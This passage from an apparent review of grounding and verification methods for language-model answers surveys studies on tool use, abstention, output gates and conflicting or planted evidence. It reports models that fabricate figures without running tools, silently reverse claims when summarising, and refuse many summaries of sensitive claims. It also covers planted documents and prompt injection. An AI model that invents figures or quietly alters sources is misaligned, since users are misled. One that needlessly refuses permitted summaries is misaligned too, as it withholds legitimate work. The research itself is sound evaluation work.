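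When Sonnet had to translate the questions itself, EG-VAR gave the expected answer to 101 of the 120, fewer than Sonnet managed with just the table. It gave no answer to eight. Of the 11 answers that differed from the expected ones, Ren attributes five to ambiguous questions, two to mistakes in the benchmark and four to bad translations. Those four give the headline error rate of 3.3%. The paper also gives a rate of 1.7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, but an appendix describes running Opus only on the nine questions that Sonnet had mistranslated or failed to finish, so the 1.7% does not include any new mistakes Opus might make on the other 111.

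Another test used tables altered to contradict what the models had learned in training, and measured how many of 20 answers agreed with the tables.

| Change to the table | Model | Table alone | With tools | EG-VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Modest (10–25%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

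In one altered table, Egypt had a population of 12 and Yemen about 25 million. Sonnet looked up both numbers but answered in all three attempts that Egypt's population was larger. Adding "According to the table below" to the question made no difference. So a model may answer from stored knowledge even after receiving the right tool result. Haiku, the weaker model, always followed its tools, so the proof improved on tool use only for Sonnet.

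The test counts an answer as a success if it matches the table, even when the table is false. One of the modest changes lowered Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa at 4,634, and EG-VAR answered that Monte Rosa was higher, as the table implied. Such a proof shows that the answer follows by valid steps from recorded query results. It assumes that the table's contents, the software that runs the queries, the Lean kernel with about 1,000 lines of supporting definitions, and the rules about what the columns mean are all correct. If a rule named the wrong column as the crater's name, the kernel would certify wrong answers. The kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement matches the user's question.

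### Grid-Mind and the tool that never ran

EG-VAR certifies nothing without a tool result. A system that lets the model reply in its own words lacks this safeguard, even if software does every calculation. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an assistant for deciding whether a power grid can accept a new solar farm, data centre or other connection. A language model interprets the request and calls simulation tools, which compute all the voltages and loads.

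One question was about the maximum load at bus 14, a connection point in a standard test network. A tool can find this limit to within about 1 megawatt (MW) by simulating the network at different loads and halving the range each time. The model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 MW without calling the tool. That was about 33 times the verified limit of 3.9 MW. The design ensured that simulated values came from the simulator, but it didn't prevent the model from giving a number without running a simulation.

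One of the three defences Shamseldein added is an instruction in the prompt not to state specific values for the grid unless they come from a simulation or a published standard. As with any instruction, the model can fail to follow it.

Another approach has software, rather than the model, decide when to use the tool. Before the model receives a question, the software looks for wording that asks about the capacity of a particular bus or the best bus for a connection. If it finds any, it runs the capacity search itself or asks the user for missing details. This gives a structural guarantee that the search will run, but only for questions the software recognises. It might miss an engineer's question such as "How big a factory could bus 14 handle?"

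The last defence scans the finished reply for phrases such as a number followed by "MW". If no simulation or other analytical tool ran during that turn, the software adds a warning but leaves the number in place. If one did run, the software adds no warning, even if the number in the reply differs from the tool's result.

These defences had no measured effect on fabrication because there was none to prevent. In the experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 each answered eight capacity questions with the last two defences on and again with them off. Both models called the capacity tool every time, and the scanner found no invented numbers. The defences did reduce the average response time, from 94 seconds to 28 for R1 and from 36 to 25 for V3.

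The instruction in the prompt seems to have stayed in place throughout, and it may have been enough. The sample of eight questions was also small. A model that skips the tool on one question in five would still use it for all eight about 17% of the time. Shamseldein says the defences are not a formal guarantee. A stronger design would reject any MW figure the model writes and accept only placeholders linked to a simulation from the same conversation.

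### Correct calculations of the wrong thing

When software does supply every number, the model can still ask it for the wrong one. In the four questions that Sonnet mistranslated for EG-VAR, Lean correctly accepted a proof of the wrong statement:

| Question | What the formal statement asked for | Certified answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many hurricanes occurred in September? | Entries that read exactly "September", leaving out those such as "September 1979" | 9 | 19 |
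| What is the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies? | The average for all oil and gas companies in the table | $241.6 billion | $276.06 billion |
| How many more total goals did the top forward score than the top midfielder? | The difference in league goals | 6 | 7 |
| What is the average prominence of peaks over 3,000 metres in the Democratic Republic of the Congo? | The average for such peaks in every country | 2,345.8 metres | 2,606.25 metres |

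Models make the same mistakes when they write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. *EntSQL* (2026) tested models on business questions that also required them to consult company documents. In 54.6% of the failures, the main fault was a wrong filter, as in the hurricane question. Another 14.4% used the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit, and 10% combined the data wrongly.

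Such queries usually run without an error message. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) describes a table that records how much stock a company holds on successive dates. Models often added up the quantities for all the dates, which made the total about 1,000 times too large, and a placeholder would have inserted that total into the answer unchanged.

The formula can also be wrong. *GROUND* (2026) gives examples from car dealerships. One query counts each line of a repair order as a separate order, and another includes warranty work in the revenue from paying customers. In a third example, the company has never approved a formula for "customer lifetime value", so the model makes one up, though every input to the calculation may be genuine.

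Developers can reduce these errors by defining each measure once in software, with its formula and filters, and having the model choose from the approved list. The model might still choose the wrong measure, but it could no longer invent one. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) offers some support. Its baseline systems wrote valid SQL but achieved a "Business Truth Rate" of only 27.5% to 30%. Most of the improvement came from fixed rules and checks, not from a better or larger model. A single correct query didn't always exist, because some questions had two reasonable meanings and the database could not answer others.

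Units and time periods are easier to protect because software can store them with the value and print all three together. Checking a number that the model has typed is less reliable. For example, the rule for changes of scale in Proof-Carrying Numbers would accept 430 as a match for a stored value of 430,000, even if the text didn't include the word "thousand".

False interpretations of correct numbers are harder to prevent. In one of the datasets that Fan, Li and colleagues used, researchers compared brain scans of obese people and people of normal weight, grouped by body mass index (BMI), and found 10,041 connections that differed. When they also adjusted for each person's exact BMI, only eight differences remained. A report that gave the correct figure of 10,041 would still be false if it presented those differences as an effect of obesity independent of BMI.

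Claim-locked reporting avoids this by printing both counts together and telling the model not to use phrases such as "independent obesity effect". But a developer had to foresee the mistake and write a rule for it, and the model still writes the connecting text. The brain-scan reports averaged 0.75 strongly worded, unqualified sentences, compared with 2.25 for the template.

Checking the numbers in the finished text may not catch errors. One report on a drug trial stated the opposite of the actual result, but FActScore, an automated measure of factual support, gave it a perfect score because its numbers appeared in the source.

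## What the model invents when evidence is missing, and checks that stop it

The Grid-Mind assistant made up a capacity when it had no simulation result to report. Designs that withhold information create gaps like this deliberately. If the model can still write freely, it may fill the gap with an invention, and the design may then cause more fabrication than it prevents.

### Less evidence, more invention

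In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had language models explain credit card recommendations that other software had calculated. The software takes a household's spending and goal, such as cashback, and finds the best combination of one to three cards. In one version of the test, the model received the full calculation and lists of the names and numbers it could use. In the other, it received only the goal, the chosen cards and a brief breakdown of the result. A program then looked for claims with numbers that weren't on the permitted list, and gave the model one chance to correct them.

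The table shows the share of claims that still had such a number, worked out from Gupta's counts for 150 explanations per model and version.

| Model | With the full calculation | With the summary only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 0.1% | 25% |

Some of these numbers are not inventions, because the program also rejects correct figures in the wrong format. Only the models with the full calculation had seen the permitted formats from the start, so the real difference in fabrication is probably smaller than the table shows. Sonnet made fewer claims when it had only the summary, about 5 per explanation compared with 12, but it still included unsupported numbers.

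The best-known experiments on missing evidence used models that are now old. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to determine Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A document can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false.

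The researchers used three sets of questions and had a model judge whether the retrieved documents were sufficient to answer each question. The model's judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The researchers judged answers by whether they were true, and counted incorrect ones as hallucinations.

Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when given no documents, but on only 18.6% when given retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Retrieval improved accuracy overall, so many of the extra answers were correct. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Wrong answers usually outnumbered abstentions even when the documents were sufficient, although correct answers were more common there.

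Joren and colleagues suggest that giving a model any context may make it more confident. If so, a page on the right subject that lacks the answer can be worse than no page.

Leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions even when the documents were insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess. For others, the model supplied a missing fact from its stored knowledge, such as that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. A strict requirement for support would block all these correct answers, as it blocked "Canberra" in the earlier example. The researchers did better by combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, which raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Training models to reply "I don't know" was less successful, because they still gave wrong answers more often than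 they abstained.

### Tests in which models abstained

A later experiment found almost no guessing when evidence was missing, even though it used much smaller models. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced the passages containing the answer to each of 1,000 questions with five closely related passages that didn't contain it. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters were told to abstain if the information was insufficient, and they answered at most 3% of the questions.

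The reply format may explain much of this. Software forced every reply to include a field containing either "answer" or "abstain", so the model always had abstaining as an ordinary option. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than 4% of the questions even when the instructions didn't mention abstaining. Models that write free text don't have this field.

The choice of remaining passages also matters. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) removed the supporting passage from legal questions, along with others on the same topic. Models refused 95% of the time when the replacements were random and 90% when they were chosen using GloVe, a fairly crude way of matching words by meaning. The paper attributes these high rates to the replacements being obviously unrelated to the question. But Setiawan used closely related passages and still saw very little guessing, so that can't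 be the whole explanation.

The form in which a model receives a document can affect whether the model abstains from answering. Some systems save memory by replacing a document's text with a Cartridge, a compressed block of the model's internal data. *Cartridges++* (2026) tested models on questions unrelated to the document, using a prompt that never mentioned abstaining. Models abstained on 36% to 98% of the questions when they had the full document, no document, or a version compressed by discarding parts of the internal data. With a Cartridge, they abstained on at most 10% because they answered from the irrelevant document.

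### Choosing a precedent when the right one is missing

A model that can only choose from a list of real precedents may still choose badly if the right one isn't on the list. *Commit or Abstain?*, published in October 2026, tested this with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. In each passage, a judge cites a case and briefly states what the court decided, known as its holding. The test hides the holding and offers five candidates, plus the option "none of these". In 1,670 of the passages, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one, so "none" was the right answer.

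Six language models chose one of the wrong holdings in these passages, at rates from 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 85.6% for GPT-4o mini. All the holdings were real, so these choices were errors, not fabrications. Picking an option at random would give a rate of 83%, so GPT-4o mini did no better than chance at recognising that the correct holding was missing. The models are mostly small and cheap, and they ran with little or no reasoning, so a frontier model might do considerably better. But more reasoning isn't a reliable remedy, because *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers twenty datasets, found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

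The experiment also included decision models, which return a probability for each option and generate no text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the passages where no correct holding was offered. But it wrongly abstained on 26.2% of the passages where one was, compared with under 8% for each of the six language models. A low rate of wrong choices can therefore be misleading on its own. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose a wrong holding in 21.8% of the passages with no correct one before any special training, mainly because it chose "none" most of the time whether or not that was right.

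Requiring two models to agree reduced wrong citations. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of all passages. When the system accepted its answer only if a decision model made the same choice, the rate fell to 9.4%. But the system also sent 12.7% of passages to a person unnecessarily, up from 3%. The share of correct outcomes hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78%, but it includes passages that the system rightly flagged as having no correct holding. A lawyer would therefore have had noticeably more to check.

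### Evidence that arrives late

Evidence may also be missing only temporarily, as when a laboratory result arrives after a model has started to discuss a diagnosis. For *MedBench v5*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made eight versions of each of 90 medical cases. One version was complete, and the others left out important results, delayed them until a later message, added a contradictory statement, or combined these changes. A separate model then read each conversation and marked claims unsupported by the information released so far.

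Omitting or delaying evidence barely changed how often the tested models introduced unsupported claims, but it made them more likely to repeat those claims in later messages and reason from them. This effect was strongest when some evidence was missing and the rest came late.

In the cases with medical images, this combination led Gemini 3.5 Flash to settle on a diagnosis too early 53% of the time, which it never did when the case was complete. The share of evidence in final answers that the case didn't support rose for all three models, from 13% to 19% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 9% to 15% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 4% to 11% for GPT-5.5, though Ding and colleagues describe this measure as relatively stable.

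The results are tentative because only 15 of the cases had images. The automatic scores also had a correlation of only 0.26 with human ratings in a check of 440 answers from the wider benchmark.

If the pattern is real, it affects systems that retrieve evidence in stages. When new evidence arrives, the software could start a fresh prompt that includes the evidence but leaves out the model's earlier draft. The model would then have no previous guess to build on.

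### When withholding material reduced invention

Withholding information had the opposite effect in a study of network security. A network intrusion detection system compares traffic with rules that describe known attacks. Experts usually write these rules by hand. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 27 open models write them from a list of a network's devices and descriptions of their vulnerabilities. In some runs, the models also received exploits, which are sample programs that attack those vulnerabilities.

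The researchers counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address from outside the network or referred to an unrelated vulnerability. The rate was 2.81% without the exploits and 12.91% with them. This measure catches only obvious mistakes, and a rule could pass it while failing to detect the attack.

Di Filippo and colleagues give three reasons for the increase. The exploits lengthened the average prompt from about 7,500 tokens to over 58,000, which makes it easier for the model to confuse one vulnerability with another. Exploits often contain sample IP addresses, which a model may copy into the rule. Exploits also encourage models to write more specific rules, which contain more details that can be wrong, such as a particular IP address where a general rule would match any address.

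An address copied from an exploit is an error but not a fabrication, because the developer supplied the exploit as evidence. Some of the increase may therefore involve no invention. The exploits also improved the share of rules with valid syntax, from 67% to 75%.

This result is compatible with the credit card experiment, where the withheld calculation contained the numbers that the explanation needed, and a model without them had to guess or write less. In the security study, the device list already contained the right addresses, and the exploits added others that a model could mistake for them. So withholding material can help if it removes wrong candidates for a value, but it is likely to do harm if it removes the value itself and leaves the model free to write one.

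Placeholders would let the model see the exploits without copying addresses from them, as long as software filled in each address from the device list and rejected any that the model generated.

The studies also measured different things, so their rates aren't comparable. Setiawan counted any answer given without evidence as a failure, even a correct one, while Joren and colleagues counted only incorrect answers. Any invention failed the legal test, and the security test covered two specific kinds of invention.

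### How a malformed character became a news story

Sometimes software withholds evidence by accident. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. One of these jobs goes through about 290 notes every night. A model extracts points of interest from them, and a later call to a model combines the points into a digest for the user. One night it failed as follows:

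1. Text from a web page contained a malformed character, which interrupted the software as it was writing a request to the model.
2. The server received an incomplete request and returned an error.
3. The software wrote the error message to the same channel as its results, so another program saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a point from the notes.
4. The final prompt asked the model to find connections between the saved points. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a website where developers share AI models, and the software sent this to the user as a normal digest.

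There was no crisis. The model had received error messages instead of notes and turned them into a plausible story. None of the system's over 4,000 automated tests detected the problem.

The most important fix, a single change to one command, was to send error messages to a separate channel. Wu also added instructions against fabrication to the prompts, but regards them as the last line of defence. A developer could go further by having the software check for real notes before calling the model, and cancel the digest if there are none.

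A failed search can also look like a search that found nothing. In another of Wu's cases, the operating system blocked some diagnostic tools from reading a disk. The tools returned empty results, which the software recorded as normal. If a hospital's software made the same mistake when searching for a patient's allergies, it could print "No allergies recorded" even without a language model.

In a third case, a model failed to produce a weekly review, and a simple backup script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. Barring the model from writing free text would not have prevented this.

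People reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the 22 failures. These failures show that a withholding design needs to distinguish missing evidence from a fault in the software that supplies it. They can't show how common such failures are, because they all come from one system and Wu included only those that had gone unnoticed for a time.

### Four tests on one sentence

Checks on the output can stop some inventions even when the model lacks evidence. In Gupta's system, the model must state the type of each claim and list the evidence, names and numbers it uses. Software then applies four tests to this list. One example claim is that the Citi Strata Elite card "wins DINING (delta $691.60 over amex-gold)", meaning it is worth $691.60 more on restaurant spending than the American Express Gold card.

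| Test | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence exist? | The claim cites item 7, which is in the calculation's output | Pass |
| Is each name allowed? | "amex-gold" is not on the list of permitted names | Fail |
| Does the number match? | 691.60 is on the list of permitted numbers | Pass |
| Does the evidence suit this type of claim? | A comparison must cite a record of which card won a category, and item 7 is one | Pass |

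The software rejects any claim that fails even one of the four tests. It can return the claim to the model for correction, along with the reason it failed, and the user sees only claims that pass all four.

Some false claims can still pass, because a number only needs to appear somewhere in the calculation, even if it is unrelated to the evidence the claim cites. For example, a claim could pass every test if it named two permitted cards and cited a genuine record of which card won a category, but wrongly attached the $691.60 to groceries.

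The software also checks the model's list, not the sentence the user reads, so it doesn't test a number that the model leaves off the list. Three people reviewed 25 of the software's decisions and found a claim that had passed with an undeclared phrase and empty lists. Extracting the names and numbers from the sentence itself would be safer.

The tests can also be too strict. The number test compares characters, so it rejects 2400.0 if the permitted form is 2400.00. Mainly because of such differences, the software rejected four claims that the reviewers unanimously accepted.

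After one round of corrections, only 54.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's claims passed, even though the model had the full calculation. All 841 rejected claims failed the test for the type of evidence, and only one also had an unpermitted number, so the rejection rate shouldn't be read as a hallucination rate. A second round of corrections made no clear difference. Weaker models left less to show the user, and about a quarter of GPT-4o mini's explanations had no claims that passed. Gupta didn't compare the system with a fixed template, which could print results directly from the calculation so that the model couldn't get the numbers wrong.

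### Blocking numbers as the model writes

*LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) describes a filter that acts before the model writes a number. At each step, the filter checks whether any of the most probable next tokens would produce a string of digits that the source doesn't contain. It heavily reduces the scores of the tokens that would, so the model usually continues with something else. Beccard tested the filter on 942 summarization prompts and counted the unsupported numbers that the models wrote in digits.

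| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 157 | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71 | 25 |

The filter added only 5% to 9% to the running time. Its rule should have excluded all of these numbers, but about two dozen per model still got through. According to Beccard, the most likely reason is beam search, in which software develops several versions of a text at once and keeps the most probable. The tests used four versions, and a number that the filter had penalised in one could return through another.

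The filter can also be set to skip the check when the model gives its next token a very high probability. This saves time but could let through an invented token if its probability is high enough. A developer who wants a guarantee should therefore also search the finished text for digits that aren't in the source and block them.

Neither check would catch numbers written in words. When Beccard included them, unsupported numbers fell by 52% for Qwen and 65% for Mistral, compared with 66% and 86% for digits alone.

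The filter also can't distinguish a correct calculation from an invented number. In one of Beccard's examples, a company's revenue is 2,400 million in 2021 and 3,100 million in 2022. The filter would block the correct growth rate of 29% because that number isn't in the source, but it would allow a model to give 2,400 million as the 2022 revenue.

Beccard also tried replacing the number rule with a small model trained to recognise any unsupported claim. It reduced the unsupported passages in Llama 2's summaries by about 27% but made them take over eight times as long to write. It had no statistically significant effect on Qwen or Mistral.

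### An instruction and a gate

Deciding whether there is enough evidence for a whole answer is harder than looking up a number. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested an instruction to abstain together with a gate, which is software that can block the model's answer. The gate uses three scores between 0 and 1. The first, A, measures how well three replies to the same question agree. P measures how similar the reply remains when the software rephrases the question. C is the share of the reply's main words that occur in the supplied text. The gate combines them into a measure of missing support:

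S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

It blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models under four conditions, using 50 questions in five groups of ten. In the first four groups, the supplied text contained the answer, lacked it, gave two contradictory answers, or covered only a related topic. In the fifth, the text lacked the answer and the question came with pressure to reply confidently. The table gives the share of all questions on which the models hallucinated, which mostly means answering when they should have abstained.

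| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction only | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gate only | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini too cautious on one of the ten questions that they could have answered. The gate allowed all ten, but it failed on seven of the ten questions with contradictory sources, where both models chose one source's answer and the gate let it through. Their replies looked well supported because they were consistent and used words from the supplied text. In these cases, A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even those minimums give an S of about 0.54, just under the limit.

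Hintsanen concludes that the two mechanisms compensate for each other's weaknesses, but the evidence is thin. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the combination performed as well as the instruction alone and still produced the unnecessary refusal. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it prevented one more hallucination in 50 questions.

The gate was more useful in a second test, which had 100 questions and no supporting text. Any answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one. The instruction alone stopped the two newer models from answering any questions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 38. The gate alone blocked 98 to 100 of the answers from each model. Hintsanen describes this as a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on the model's ability.

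The formula doesn't guarantee that protection. Without any text, C is zero, but a model that always gives the same answer can still score 1 for both A and P. S is then only 0.33, and the gate lets the answer through. A model that has firmly learned a common misconception could therefore pass. A simpler way to guarantee protection when there is no text is for the software to return "no evidence found" without calling the model.

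### "Zero hallucination" as a claim about the system

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) argue that although any language model can generate unsupported text, the surrounding system can enforce "zero hallucination". They make this claim for HALO, a design from their company, FlowX.AI. HALO retrieves approved documents, restricts the steps a model can take, checks its output, abstains when support is weak, records each step and monitors quality over time.

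Gupta's number test and Beccard's filter both accept a genuine number in the wrong place. HALO is more likely to reject such a number. When a model extracts the amount due from an invoice, HALO's software looks for that amount in the document and gives it a higher score if it appears beside a label such as "Amount Due". It also checks whether the individual items add up to the total.

Other parts of HALO use approximate matching or another model's judgement, and these can miss hallucinations. Răduță and colleagues argue that an error has to get past every layer, so the system's miss rate is the product of the individual rates. This holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of hallucinations. If their failures are unrelated, an average of 0.25% will get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 5% will. Checks that don't use a language model should reduce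 the overlap, but how much they reduce it has to be measured.

The figures in the paper's case study are illustrative and don't come from a customer, so they aren't evidence of how well HALO works in practice. In the example, an insurer's claims system has a hallucination rate of 28%, which falls to 8% after HALO finds and corrects the cause. A person reviews any extraction the software can't match to the source, so many of the remaining hallucinations would not reach the claims process. But the paper's definition of "zero hallucination" is a commitment to make failures visible, limited and correctable, so a system could meet it and still occasionally give a user an invented figure.

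## Wrong, misleading or tampered evidence

HALO and most of the other designs described so far either check an answer against its source or copy the answer from the source, so they will pass on evidence that is false, misleading, planted or altered. A model that also draws on stored knowledge can sometimes flag a figure that looks wrong, but using that knowledge can also lead it to reject a correct document.

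### An altered drug dose

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models would follow altered documents or their own knowledge. They collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a document that contained the answer. They then changed that answer by amounts ranging from slight to absurd.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitated adults. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. With a document, it answered as follows:

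| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum dose was wrong, but it was close enough to the real one for the model to ignore the document's false doses of 3, 12 and 300 mg. The model accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the real maximum. A system that only copied from the document would have printed all four false doses.

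Suppose instead that regulators had cut the maximum to 12 mg and the document was up to date. GPT-4o would presumably still have answered 20 mg, because its prompt would be the same. Overriding the document, which protects a patient when the document is false, would then be a dangerous failure of faithfulness.

When given a document with a false answer, GPT-4o adopted that answer on 61% of the questions it could answer correctly by itself. For Anthropic's Claude Opus of the time, the rate was 31%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models adopted the document's answer about 90% of the time. These models are over two years old, but the patterns in their errors are still informative. They followed a false answer more often when it was close to the correct one and when they were less confident in their own.

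GPT-4 also followed documents more often when instructed to rely only on them than when invited to use its judgement. A developer who wants to rule out unsupported answers would naturally choose the stricter prompt, which makes the model less likely to reject a wrong document.

A model's ability to detect wrong evidence also depends on how well its training covered the subject. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 58% of the drug questions correctly but only 9% of those about recent news. It might flag a creatinine result of 300 as absurd, but it can't check whether a particular patient's result was 1.1 or 2.4.

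Wu and colleagues tried using the model's confidence to choose between its own answer and one based on the document. Their method adjusted the two confidence scores for the different ranges they normally have, then kept the answer with the higher score. On an even mix of cases where only the document was right and cases where only the model was right, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of cases in which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

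The even mix favours this method, because false documents are presumably much rarer in practice. By these figures, the method helps only if the document is wrong in at least about a quarter of such disagreements. It could therefore do more harm than good in a well-kept collection.

### Corrections that the reader can't see

A model that disagrees with a document can refuse to use it, add a warning or quietly change its content. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do each. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the finding of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in whether the claim agreed with what models believe or contradicted it. They asked 22 models, some of which were different training stages of the same model, to summarize the documents. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported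 the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate disclaimer.

Every model was less faithful to documents that contradicted it, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reported only two thirds of the contradictory claims as written.

Sonnet's departures were often refusals, which alert the user to a problem. When the claims were unsafe or socially sensitive, it refused to write 46.6% of the summaries and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%, up from 6.2% before a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Someone who reads a silently reversed summary has no reason to check the source.

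An instruction to stay faithful helped most models but made five of the fifteen tested less faithful. The instruction barred them from adding any knowledge, opinion or judgement, which also ruled out disclaimers. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a disputed claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. With the instruction, its faithfulness on one group of sensitive claims fell by 26.3 points.

Even asking a model to copy the text didn't ensure that it would. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for a nearly word-for-word extract of each document's conclusion, Sonnet's gap widened to 45.4 points. Software that prints a passage by its number would prevent such copying errors.

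The invented studies may exaggerate how often models reverse a claim. In a test with 328 real posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of the summaries by seven models were unfaithful, but most of these softened the post's claims and hardly any reversed them.

When a model contradicts its document, the error may be the model's. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. In the paper's tests, Google's Gemma 3n contradicted the supplied passages 91 times, compared with 51 for Gemma 4, and got clinical facts wrong that were stated in those passages. A developer therefore can't treat every contradiction as a sign that the document is false.

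### Ignoring good evidence and following bad evidence

*HealthContradict* (2025) measures both kinds of mistake on health questions. Meditron3 8B, a medical model, kept a wrong answer after reading a correct document in 38.3% of cases and abandoned a correct answer after reading a false document in 31.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the general model it is based on, the rates were 66.5% and 58.7%. Reducing one mistake therefore doesn't always increase the other, and a model with more knowledge of a subject may be better at judging which documents to trust.

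Both models ignored correct documents more often than they followed false ones, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. Which error is more common evidently depends on the models and the questions.

In the one relevant test that Cohen and colleagues report, their knowledgeless model, which holds few facts, was no easier to fool than an ordinary one. When they added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the evidence, the knowledgeless model scored 82.6 and the ordinary one 78.5. The knowledgeless model also abstained more often (23% versus 14%). But they didn't replace the answer itself with a false one, so a careful reader could usually still find it.

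In a closer test, models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained to search followed false evidence more readily than ordinary models did. Placeholders should make this problem worse, because a model given only PERSON442 and GPE861 in place of a person's name and birthplace can't detect that the birthplace is wrong.

### Planted documents

If a system searches the web or a shared collection, anyone who can add documents there can plant a false one. Printing quotations word for word doesn't protect against this, because the false text can still appear in the shaded box that readers have learned to trust.

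*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions with altered documents. Some documents had a changed name or date, while others contained a contradiction or distracting material. The model still answered more questions correctly with the altered documents (63%) than with no documents (44.7%).

In a harsher test, the supplied text asserted a common misconception, and accuracy was only 15%. Chen and colleagues present this as a worst case. Both tests begin after the false text has reached the model, so they don't measure how often an attacker could get it there.

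Planted text can also contain instructions, and training a model to resist these instructions may make it less likely to report them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) found that a model with such training flagged 54.6% of suspicious messages, compared with 89.8% for the model without it.

### A sales representative's assurances

Misleading evidence can also come from someone who is merely optimistic. In *Persuaded, Not Informed*, Balakavi (2026) studied 100 simulated sales calls from CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark of business tasks. For each call, a model had to decide whether the customer was a realistic prospect and, if not, name the reasons, which could be too small a budget, no authority to buy, no real need, or a deadline the company couldn't meet.

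In Balakavi's illustration, a customer has about $4,000 and wants nine units of a product within a day. The representative replies that this fits the budget and that installation takes a day. But at $599.99 each, the nine units cost $5,399.91, and company policy allows three days to install an order of that size. The transcript of the conversation contains the representative's opinion, while the right answers depend on the company's price list and installation policy.

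The representatives promised a workable timeline in all 100 calls and a sufficient budget in 76. The budget or timeline was actually unacceptable in 35 deals, and in 31 of these the representative had claimed the opposite.

Balakavi gave the transcripts of those 31 deals to seven models from four companies. The models approved between 87% and 97% of them, and newer models did no better than older ones. Claude Fable 5.1 approved 93.5%, the same as GPT-4o from 2024, and GPT-5.6 Sol approved 90.3%. In the alternative design, the model only extracts facts such as the products, quantities, budget and deadline, and code checks them against the price list and the policy. With the same seven models, this design caught between 81% and 90% of the bad deals.

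The comparison is unfair because the code had the price list and the models didn't. A model with only the transcript couldn't work out the cost, though it could have treated the representative's claim as unverified. The result shows that models readily accept an interested party's claim when nothing they are given contradicts it. Balakavi also acknowledges that the study doesn't prove that the claims caused the mistakes. Proving that would require changing only the claim in the transcript.

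A second experiment gave the records to the model as text. Strict accuracy, the share of the 100 calls for which the model named exactly the right set of reasons, fell from 41% to 18% for GPT-4o mini and, in a similar run, from 53% to 20% for GPT-4o. The models had gone from accepting the representative's claims to reporting problems in deals that were fine. GPT-4o mini listed all the real problems more often than before, 67% of the time compared with 58%, but also listed problems that didn't exist. Prompting it to be conservative lowered its strict accuracy further, to 11%. With extraction and code, its strict accuracy reached 85%.

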